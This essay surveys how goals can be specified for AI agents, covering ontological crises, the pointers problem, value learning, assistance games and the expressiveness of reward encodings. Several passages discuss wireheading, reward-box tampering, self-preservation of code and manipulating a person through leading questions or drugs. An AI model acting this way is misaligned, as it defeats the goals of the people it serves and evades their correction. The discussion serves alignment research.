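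The second robot also has a reason to keep its camera working. Suppose there is no trolley, and pushing a box that is already in room B sends it out through a far door. The robot should push once, look, and push again only if the image shows the box in room A. This plan leaves the box in room B with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.912. With a covered lens, the best it can do is push once and stop, which succeeds with probability 0.8.

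One of Hibbard's examples works in the same way. A hidden variable keeps its value, true or false, for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent gets a point at each step if its previous action matched the variable's new value. An agent that keeps watching can predict the value with certainty at three steps in four and must guess at the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that no such agent will deceive itself. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world gains nothing from further observation.

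Another difficulty is that the agent has to learn its model, so nobody knows in advance what variables the model will contain. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a description that the agent later matches against its model. For example, the designer could identify a particular person by a name, an address and some photographs. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard concludes that the method cannot work in arbitrary surroundings but should work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what exists.

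He assumes that a suitable matching algorithm is available but does not describe one. This seems to be the proposal's weak point, because much of the original problem returns in the matching. The robot's model will probably have one variable for the box and another for the camera's picture of the box, and photographs of the box could fit either. If the algorithm selects the variable for the picture, the robot will still tape over its lens.

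Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Greater accuracy can also cause a problem, because a better model may no longer contain the thing the goal is about.

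### Diamonds without atoms

Suppose a designer wants an agent to make as much diamond as possible. In the agent's model, atoms are the basic constituents of matter, so the designer defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and sets the utility to the number of such atoms. The agent then learns better physics, and its new model describes particles or quantum fields, with nothing labeled "carbon atom". The agent's ontology, the set of basic kinds of things in its model, has changed. The new model contains nothing that the utility function counts, so every plan has a utility of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

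A chemist could repair the definition by specifying that a carbon atom has six protons. But this fact is not in the old model, and an automatic search for the closest match might choose atoms with six neutrons. That description fits about 99% of natural carbon, but it leaves out the heavier carbon-13 and includes the most common form of boron. Both definitions fit nearly all the carbon the agent has encountered, but an agent looking for the easiest way to raise its score might find a case where they differ.

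De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. In his example, which resembles test goal 2, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts quantum physics. A goal that concerned only the agent's observations would avoid the crisis, since these stay the same whatever model the agent uses to explain them. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

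### Translating a goal between models

De Blanc instead translates the utility function. He considers models with finitely many hidden states, in which the agent's actions affect the next state and the state determines how likely each observation is. A map φ gives, for each state *s* of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state *r* of the old one. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

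U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. If one translates a state of the new model into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar observations. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A program then adjusts the maps in small steps to reduce the total disagreement.

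He tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies this map to a different goal, in which the old locations are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

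| New location | Matching old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

These answers are what most people would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the two ends but less accurate for the middle. Location 3 is recovered with a probability of only 28%, and otherwise the result is nearly always one of its neighbours. Translating a goal of standing exactly in the middle of the five locations there and back would therefore not preserve it well.

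De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally feasible for large models. The method also assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Going from a corridor of four locations to one of five is also a far smaller change than going from atoms to quantum fields.

The method is also limited because it matches states only by how they behave and what the agent observes in them. Suppose the old model has one state for "box in room B", and the new model separates a full box from an empty one that looks and moves the same. Both new states would get the old state's utility, although the owner probably wanted the contents moved too.

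People usually keep their goals through similar changes of belief. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that this is because everything people value belongs to high-level models, which describe tables and chairs rather than quarks. A jeweller who recognises diamonds by their hardness and sparkle can keep wanting them whatever physicists conclude about atoms. This suggests writing goals at the level people use to think about them. But models at different levels don't match perfectly, so the agent still has to translate between them. Demski and Garrabrant also want an account of what happens to values when a high-level model changes radically.

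### The pointers problem

High-level concepts can also fail to correspond to anything real. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just wanting to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI trying to help this person should do.

Wentworth argues that human values in general have this structure. They depend on latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Some of these may not correspond to anything real, and others are things the person will never find out about. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, but never learn whether they are. A person may even value the happiness of people they have never thought about.

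The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own, better model, that model may lack the variables the person values. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions directly does not avoid the problem, because the person would have to understand what each action would do. Someone in premodern times, for example, could not have given a useful opinion on a plan that involved genetic engineering.

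Test goal 1 has a mild version of the same problem. The owner's model divides the house into rooms, while the robot's might contain only surfaces and objects. In an ordinary house, the robot can treat "room B" as the space inside certain walls. If builders knock down the wall between rooms A and B, the robot may have a perfect map and still not know where the box should go, and the owner might not know either.

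Watching the owner is not enough to settle such questions. As Wentworth points out, people act on their estimates of what they value, so their behaviour can't show how much they care about things their choices never affect. It also doesn't show where their estimates are wrong.

The best reason for optimism is that some concepts are useful to anyone. Wentworth expects that an alien or an AI with a very different model would still recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about the next. If good predictors tend to arrive at the same concepts, a designer can refer to a tree or a box and expect a capable agent to have a matching variable. This argument works best for things with clear boundaries and many similar examples. It is weaker for "room B" after the wall comes down and does not work at all for ghosts. Even for trees, a shared pattern does not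 settle whether a sapling or a stump counts.

### Assigning value to propositions

These difficulties may come partly from the common assumption that a utility function takes a complete physical description of the world as its input. If a goal is about beauty, the utility function then has to detect beauty in a description of quarks, or whatever else physics treats as basic. When the physical theory changes, the input changes too.

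Demski rejects this view in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He draws on the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent gives a probability and a value to each proposition it can consider. "The box is in room B" can have a value, just as a claim about quarks can. The agent does not need complete descriptions of the world, and such descriptions need not exist, since it may always be possible to add more detail.

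The values have to fit together. If X and Y cannot both be true, and at least one of them has a probability above 0, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The value of "X or Y" is the average of the values of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot thinks the box will arrive intact with probability 0.72, arrive smashed with probability 0.08, and otherwise not arrive. If an intact arrival is worth 1 and a smashed one is worth 0, then "the box arrives" is worth (0.72 × 1 + 0.08 × 0)/0.80 = 0.9.

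The formula also allows an agent to start with the value of a general proposition and add detail later. Suppose an agent values "this stone is a diamond" at 10, then learns that some diamonds come from mines and others from laboratories. It thinks the stone is a mined diamond with probability 0.3 and a laboratory diamond with probability 0.1. The values it gives the two kinds must average 10 when weighted by these probabilities. Valuing both kinds at 10 satisfies the formula, but so does valuing mined diamonds at 12 and laboratory diamonds at 4, because (0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 4)/0.4 = 10. The agent's old goal therefore limits its new one without fully determining it.

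The agent can also handle some goals that depend on an endless future. In Demski's example, pushing a button at any time is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. As with the cat that might still come home, no amount of waiting can show that the button will never be pushed, so no computer can calculate this utility from the history alone. An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. At 90%, its situation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the probability drops to 50% after many days of waiting, the value drops to 0.

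A reviewer of the essay agrees that ontology is a real problem but thinks Demski at most hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their values. The reviewer doubts that anyone needs utilities that a computer can't calculate, and points out that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that defines utilities over computations, addresses the ontology problem while keeping utility functions.

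The criticism about ontology seems right. Jeffrey's formula works well when a new model divides an old concept into finer ones, as with the two kinds of diamond. But when the old concept disappears, as when "carbon atom" has no counterpart in the new physics, the formula doesn't determine which new propositions should inherit its value. It still removes one obstacle, because an agent that values "the stone is a diamond" directly can keep doing so while revising its beliefs about what diamonds are made of.

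### An agent inside the world it scores

So far, the agent has looked at the world from outside, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant use this comparison to explain what that view leaves out. Their player, Alexei, sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, as a household robot does.

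Emmy is smaller than her world, so her model can't include every detail, and none of the hypotheses she considers can be exactly true. Her model can also affect what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants an accurate map of a road that is still being built. If the builders see the map and always build the road differently, no map will be accurate. "An accurate map of the road" is a clear physical goal, but the mapmaker can't treat the road as fixed while drawing it.

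Jeffrey's formula also has a problem when the agent is part of the world. The robot's own actions are facts about the world, so "the robot fetches the trolley" is a proposition with a probability. If the robot knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't fetch the trolley, this probability is 0, and working out what would happen if it did means dividing 0 by 0. The robot then can't compare fetching the trolley with pushing, even though fetching it might be better. An agent needs some other way to reason about actions that it knows it won't take, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as an open problem.

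For physical goals, the most important consequence is that the part of the agent that scores outcomes is also a physical object. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent with a black box inside it that issues rewards. If the agent's goal is to get high rewards from the box, it has a reason to tamper with it. If the agent instead uses the box to score the expected outcomes of its plans, a plan to tamper with it gets a low score, because tampering doesn't achieve what the box is designed to measure. Hibbard's agents choose plans in this second way, and he proves that such an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, provided it changes itself only for a strict improvement and its surroundings can neither read nor alter its program.

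A real robot can't count on the second condition, because its program is on a chip that a power surge or a person can change. Ring and Orseau study what happens when the surroundings can change an agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best policy for a reinforcement learner with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The learner can use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step, so only a change to its code could reduce its reward.

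Directly scoring plans removes the incentive to tamper with the scoring, but the designer still has to specify what to score. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a merely decent method of recognising objects could bring the original problem back, because an agent searching for high scores may find things that fool the method. Defining the goal in terms of people's wishes instead of objects is also risky, because the agent can change people too. If a drug made people want nothing except more of it, an agent with the goal of giving people what they want might give them the drug to make them easier to satisfy.

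## Goals learned from people instead of written down

Someone might reasonably ask a household robot to "keep the flat pleasant", but few people could define that goal. A list of conditions such as clean floors, fresh air and no loud noise would be incomplete, and some items would be wrong on some days, since Ann might enjoy the noise of a party. Yet she can usually tell whether the flat is pleasant within seconds of coming home.

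The best case for learning goals starts from the fact that people can often recognise success without being able to define it. If Ann's judgement is the standard, any definition is only an attempt to predict her judgement, so a designer may do better to program the robot to find out what she means. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that programmers already have machines learn tasks that are too complex to program explicitly.

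The proposal has three main versions. The robot can weigh several candidate goals, play a cooperative game in which only Ann knows the rewards, or take the goal as an English sentence and rely on its training to interpret it.

### Weighing candidate goals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed "value learners", agents that maximise a utility function they don't initially know. The designer supplies the candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. For every history *h*, the rule gives each candidate *U* a probability P(U | h). The value of an action *a* is then

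V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The agent predicts which histories might follow an action and scores each history against every candidate goal. It weights each score by how probable that goal would be given that history.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to Ann meaning "tidy" by "pleasant", and a 40% probability to her meaning "quiet". It can vacuum, sit still, or ask her and then do what she prefers. Asking interrupts her reading, which lowers the utility by 0.1.

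| Plan | Utility if she means tidy | Utility if she means quiet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sit still | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then act | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Asking scores highest only because the robot scores each future with the probabilities it would have by then. If it kept its present probabilities, it would rate vacuuming at 0.6 and sitting still at 0.4 whatever Ann answered. Asking would then score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.42, which is less than 0.6, so the robot would vacuum without asking. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point about a drone that has to deliver a sandwich.

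A robot that judges actions by its future goals might look for a way to give itself an easy goal. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that it can't do this by tampering with its own hardware, because the updates follow an abstract rule about histories and are not a physical process. But if the rule is badly chosen, the robot can still steer itself towards an easy goal. Suppose Ann agrees with almost any leading question, and the rule counts every "yes" as her true preference. The robot could then ask "You'd rather I sat still, wouldn't you?" and end up with a goal that it can achieve by doing nothing.

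Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why this problem does not arise in the same way when an agent learns facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and they can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He finds that designers can fully solve the problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though he thinks this design may be too restrictive. In the example, the rule must account for how Ann responds to leading questions. If she would say "yes" regardless of what she wanted, her "yes" should leave the probabilities unchanged, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

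Whether such an agent really learns its goal is a separate puzzle. Petersen illustrates it with AlphaZero, which learned to value its queen in chess only as a means to winning and will give it up if that wins the game. An agent that revised its final goal would similarly need some standard for judging the revision, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this conclusion. He imagines an agent whose goal is to realise the values someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the agent finds out more about the writer, it revises its beliefs about the goal while keeping the same goal.

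Petersen thinks this is still learning in the sense that matters. When Ebenezer Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer, we can say that he always wanted to be happy and found out what that involved. On this view, an agent can learn a final goal if the goal starts out vague enough to be made more specific.

The inner sum in Dewey's formula, Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h), depends only on *h*, so it is itself a utility function over histories. A value learner can therefore have only goals that such functions can express, and test goal 7, for which 99% is no better than 95%, is as awkward to express as before. The formula does add an indirect way to specify a utility function that nobody could write out.

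### Assistance games

The robot could watch Ann instead of asking her. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer someone's reward function from their behaviour, usually assuming that they act optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using these methods to make robots helpful. First, a robot that learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee should help them get it, not want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

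They fix both flaws by treating the situation as a game, now often called an assistance game. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. At each step, both players observe the state *s* and act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The robot's objective is always to maximize the reward that θ determines, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ.

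For the flat, θ could specify how much Ann cares about things like tidiness, quiet and warmth. If she turns the radio down, the robot assigns more probability to values of θ for which quiet matters to her. Its reward depends on what Ann wants, so it has a reason to learn her preferences even without a separate goal of learning.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the person should teach the robot. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, but the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

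| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot then makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.02 | 90 paperclips | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 more. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but shows that she is nearly indifferent, and gains 4.1 from the robot's choice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the best behaviour in such games as "pedagogic" for the person and "pragmatic" for the robot, which interprets her actions as deliberate hints. This works only if she is giving hints. If she made one of each out of boredom, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion.

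Games in which several players have private information are extremely hard to solve in general. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs nothing from the past except its probabilities for θ. The joint problem then becomes a planning problem for a single agent. The number of hidden states in this problem is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, which can still be very large.

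For years, researchers studied only small cases. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier games had about ten possible values of θ or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. Its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to each learn nearly optimal policies over repeated rounds. It compares their reward with a set fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight, so the guarantee may cover only part of the achievable reward.

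A different problem arises when a robot learns from two people who share a flat. Suppose Ann likes it at 22 °C and Ben at 18 °C, and the robot chooses the midpoint between the temperatures they seem to prefer. If Ben sets the thermostat to 14 °C while the robot is learning, it will settle on 18 °C, exactly what he wants. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games, so people may have reason to mislead the robot. They also examine a natural deterrent, which is that people who mislead the robot are worse off while they do it. Ben, for example, has to sit in a room that is colder than he likes.

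### Goals in ordinary language

Ann could also say "keep the flat pleasant" to a robot controlled by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text. Developers often train such models further on human feedback, rewarding the kinds of responses people prefer. Ann doesn't need to supply candidate utility functions or a parameter θ, and all seven test goals are already English sentences. However, it is unclear how the sentence would guide the robot's behaviour.

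The goal could be a concept that the system learns and uses in planning. The alternative is a fixed utility function that the system maximises, but some AI researchers doubt that anyone could write one for a complex goal. A function that scored camera images would penalise the robot for looking away from a tidy room. A function that scored the robot's model of the flat would be hard to write because, as discussed earlier, nobody knows in advance what the model will contain. Designers would therefore have to let the robot learn what to value, much as it learns to recognise a chair.

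This view also separates a system's goal from its training rewards, which shape the system but need not be what it pursues. A student who promises himself a sweet after an hour of reading uses his knowledge of rewards to get the reading done, but the sweet isn't his purpose. Likewise, the robot's goal might be a concept of "pleasant" that training happened to produce. Since an agent can have concepts of rules and ways of acting as well as of outcomes, its goals could include keeping promises or being polite.

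By contrast, *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes, for the sake of argument, an AI that maximises an explicit utility function, which designers may have written by hand or had the AI learn from data. The two pictures can lead to different predictions. A robot that maximises the probability that the flat is pleasant should buy ten air purifiers if the extra nine raise that probability by 1%. Someone with an ordinary concept of keeping a flat pleasant would probably never consider this, just as people who want a coffee don't order ten in case nine fail to arrive.

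It is hard to know in advance whether a trained system would have the same restraint. Suppose developers reward a program for solving maths problems, and it never has a chance to acquire more computers during training. It may have learned the goal of solving problems by thinking about them or the goal of solving them by any means, and the training results would be consistent with both.

A learned concept will also contain mistakes, and an agent that searches for high-scoring plans tends to find them. Optimists argue that developers could correct the agent with more examples, which is reasonable for mistakes that someone notices. Their claim that plans based on such mistakes would merely make the agent behave incoherently is less convincing, because an agent can pursue a mistaken goal coherently. For example, a robot that had learned to count an empty flat as pleasant might efficiently keep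 Ann out of it.

It is difficult to test how faithfully models pursue goals stated in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book, notes that developers of these training methods mostly aim at performance on particular skills and do not measure how well models match particular values. High scores are good evidence that a model can do what a sentence describes, but a robot that aims at Ann's approval may score as well as one that aims at a pleasant flat. In simulated assistance games such as those in *AssistanceZero*, researchers can choose θ, so they can check the assistant against the true goal. However, the assistant infers the goal from a person's actions, so its success does not show that a model would interpret a sentence correctly.

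### The same behaviour from opposite goals

All three versions treat what people do or say as evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such evidence can't identify a goal without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

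Suppose Ann closes the window on cold evenings. Several descriptions of her fit this behavior equally well, but a helpful robot would act differently depending on which one it used.

| What Ann wants | How she chooses | What the robot would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| A warm flat | Always the best action | Turn up the heating |
| A cold flat | Always the worst action | Open every window |
| Nothing | By habit | Nothing in particular |
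| To do exactly what she does | Always the best action | Let her carry on |

The first two rows are an instance of a general construction. For any planner *p*, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what *p* would do with its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A competent person who pursues *R* and a perfectly incompetent one who pursues −*R* therefore act alike in every situation. More observation can't distinguish them, and Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy. In fact, every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

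The mistake could be serious. Suppose the robot can set the heating anywhere from 0 to 1. If Ann likes warmth, a setting of *x* is worth *x* to her, and if she likes cold, it is worth 1 − *x*. The safest setting is 0.5, which loses half a point either way, while the worst possible mistake loses one point. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

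Preferring the simplest description doesn't solve this problem. A program that describes the cold-loving Ann is the program for the warmth-loving Ann with two minus signs added. A short program can also turn any description of Ann into one in which she acts from habit, by working out what she would do and setting her reward to zero. Descriptions without a real goal are therefore always among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a description people would find reasonable is longer because it must specify every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

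Their result has one technical loophole. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the right description is the shortest, but they would already need to know the right description to choose that language.

### What people must add

The replies to this result add assumptions about people. The usual one is noisy rationality, under which people choose an action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If a closed window is worth 1 more to Ann than an open one, she closes it e/(e + 1), or about 73%, of the time. If an open window were worth 1 more, she would close it about 27% of the time, so a robot could soon tell from her choices which she prefers.

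People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. If Ann forgets the bedroom window every night, a robot that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she likes a cold bedroom. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but this helps only with biases that researchers have thought of.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes a different kind of assumption, that people's values follow rationally from one another. A machine could then infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. If Ann values doing well at work and needs sleep to do so, the robot can infer that she values quiet at night even if it has never seen her react to noise. The paper suggests that researchers have overlooked this structure because they tend to represent values as simple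 utility functions.

Asking Ann what she wants does not settle what her goals are, because her answers are part of her behaviour. If she always chose the worst action for her goals, she would also give the worst answer. Nobody believes that Ann is like this. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and call these "normative assumptions".

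A language model trained on what people write about one another may learn many of these assumptions without anyone listing them. This seems the most promising reply, although treating people's judgements as correct is itself a normative assumption. The judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and others in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions.

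### What a machine's values are about

Even if the robot's training goes well, someone still has to determine what it has learned to value. Petersen compares this to an old puzzle about frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue and swallows a small metal ball flying past. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or its brain may only register small dark moving things, in which case it made no mistake. A robot trained on Ann's thumbs-up could similarly value a pleasant flat, Ann's approval or the thumbs-up signal, since the three usually go together during training.

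Petersen, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubts that there is a definite answer to what a simple frog is after. But the more ways an animal has of tracking flies, the fewer interpretations of its goal fit. If the frog also used smell and hearing, and moved to another pond when it kept catching metal balls, it would be more plausible that it was after flies.

He proposes building machine goals in the same way, by giving a system many simple rewards that together point to one complex thing. A machine meant to make people happy could get rewards for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness, brain scans that show happiness and a lack of coercion, with rules about how these may be traded off against each other. No single signal would be enough, and the machine might do best by looking for whatever usually causes them all. For the flat, the signals could include clean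 surfaces, fresh air, how long Ann stays in the living room and what she tells her friends about it.

Deciding how to combine the signals is a serious difficulty, which Petersen calls the recipe problem. He illustrates it with invented scores for the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's choice between jobs at Harvard and Columbia.

| University | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
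|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The scores don't determine the choice until someone picks the weights. Petersen thinks people agonise over such decisions because some weights really are better than others, which suggests a further value, such as happiness, behind the separate scores. But people might instead agonise because the options are not fully comparable, in which case there would be no correct weights.

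A footnote in his paper raises another objection, from the philosopher Fred Dretske. If a system has a fixed list of signals, we can always say that its goal is about those signals and not about their common cause. Dretske's answer is that a system has no fixed list if it keeps learning new ways to detect that cause. This is a good reason to let the robot discover its own signs of a pleasant flat, although a designer will then find it harder to check what the robot is looking for.

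### Whether learning solves the encoding problem

Learning a goal from people moves much of the problem of encoding it into the design of the learner. Petersen makes this point about Bostrom's version of Dewey's agent, which still needs a detailed standard for judging candidate utility functions. An assistance game needs a set of possible values of θ and a model of how people act on them. A language model needs training that gives it roughly the same concept of "pleasant" as Ann has. In each case, someone has to supply either what the written goal would have contained or a reliable way to obtain it.

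Learning goals from people is still worthwhile. A single procedure for finding out what Ann means can work for the flat, the garden and her birthday party, whereas each would need its own written definition. Learning also allows for correction, because a robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to listen when Ann objects, unlike one with a finished but wrong definition.

The approach works best when someone can recognise success and the robot gets their judgement in time to use it. Ann can judge her flat every evening, but nobody can judge whether a reactor will stay safe for the next fifty years. People also can't judge the things they care about but never observe, which give rise to the pointers problem.

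The learner can also learn only goals that its own language can express. Suppose the smell of the drains bothers Ann, but all the robot's candidate goals are about tidiness or noise. Her complaints can only shift probability from one wrong candidate to another, so the robot may become almost certain that she wants less noise while the smell gets worse.

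## The case for using several encodings

The argument for using several encodings is that no single encoding is both general and usable. Encodings that an agent can readily act on leave out some ordinary goals. A designer could try to avoid these gaps by choosing a language broad enough to express every goal, but on this view, encodings that leave out very little hardly help the agent to act. It would therefore be better to have several encodings available and choose one to suit the goal.

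### Comparing 17 encodings

The most thorough evidence comes from Subramani and colleagues, who compared the expressive power of 17 encodings. They treat a goal as a ranking of policies, with ties allowed, and count one encoding as at least as expressive as another if it can produce all of the other's rankings in every environment. For every ordered pair of encodings, they prove whether the first can express everything the second can.

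Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* why a task should specify a whole ranking of policies, even though the agent will follow only one. In a complex environment, a learning program rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that the program might find instead. If a task only had to specify which policy should come out best, a Markov reward could express any task whose policy depends only on the current state and involves no random choices.

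Five of the encodings are incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express a goal that the other can't. These are temporal logic, reward machines, limit-average reward, regularised reward and what could be called a transformed total. Limit-average reward is the average reward per step over an endless run. Regularised reward adds a bonus or penalty that depends on how likely the agent is to choose each action. A transformed total applies a function to the expected total reward.

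| Encoding | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|
| Limit-average reward | Bring Ann roses on the first day |
| Temporal logic | Serve tea if possible, otherwise coffee, otherwise water |
| Reward machine | Never take any chance with the vase, with all repeated risks equally bad |
| Regularised reward | Put different flowers in the two rooms, either way round |
| Transformed total | Play each of three tunes at some point |

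Limit-average reward cannot express the goal of bringing roses on the first day, because something that happens only once has no effect on an endless average. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for bringing the roses that day and 1 point on every later day. Its average is 1.099 after a thousand days and 1.000099 after a million, and the limit is 1. Without the roses, the limit is also 1. A discounted reward or a temporal formula can easily express this goal.

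A temporal logic formula cannot rank tea, coffee and water if nothing in the environment or the policies is random. Each policy then produces exactly one history, and the formula is either true or false of that history, so the policy satisfies it with probability 1 or 0. With three policies and only two possible scores, at least two policies tie. Rewards of 1 for tea, 0 for coffee and −1 for water would rank all three.

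The vase shows the opposite weakness. Suppose a careless robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the vase at each step, forever. The vase will almost certainly break eventually, so the formula "the vase never breaks" gives this policy a score of 0 and a perfectly careful policy a score of 1. Now suppose a reward machine gives 1 point for every step that the vase is intact, with a discount factor of 0.99. The careful policy scores 100 and the careless one about 99. As the risk gets smaller, the careless policy's score approaches the careful policy's, whatever rewards the designer chooses, so no choice of rewards can give all the careless policies the same lower score. Many people would prefer the reward machine's scores, but an owner who meant that the vase must never break would not.

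Regularised reward can't express Ann's goal for the flowers because its adjustment, like a Markov reward, applies to each room separately. But it can express a preference for predictability. Ann may be equally happy for the robot to use the front door or the back door, as long as it doesn't choose at random. No utility function over single histories can express this, because the expected utility of choosing at random always lies between the utilities of the two doors.

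Transforming the total reward doesn't work for the tunes because different mixtures of tunes can have the same total, and any function of the total gives them the same value. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three tunes, playing all of them equally often earns an average of 1 per step, and so does choosing at random between the first and third. The same problem arises for any other choice of rewards.

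### Goal 7 as a lottery

Utility functions over histories can express everything that Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal logic and limit-average reward can. But they can't express test goal 7, under which the parcel should arrive with probability at least 95%, and a higher probability is no better. Subramani and colleagues prove this for a threshold of 50%, and the same argument works for 95%.

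Suppose the robot can deliver the parcel, which always succeeds, or leave it in the hall. Let *a* be the utility of the history in which the parcel arrives and *b* the utility of the one in which it doesn't. Goal 7 ranks delivering above leaving, so *a* > *b*. The robot could also roll a 20-sided die and leave the parcel in the hall only if it rolls a 20. The parcel then arrives with probability 95%, so goal 7 ranks rolling the die equal to always delivering:

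0.95a + 0.05b = a

This gives *b* = *a*, which contradicts *a* > *b*. No choice of utilities can avoid the contradiction.

A transformed total can express the goal in one line. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives, and the designer applies a function *f* to the expected reward, with f(x) = 1 if *x* is at least 0.95 and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The function has to come after the averaging, because if the designer applied *f* to each run instead, a delivered parcel would still score 1 and an undelivered one 0, and the average over runs would again be the probability of arrival.

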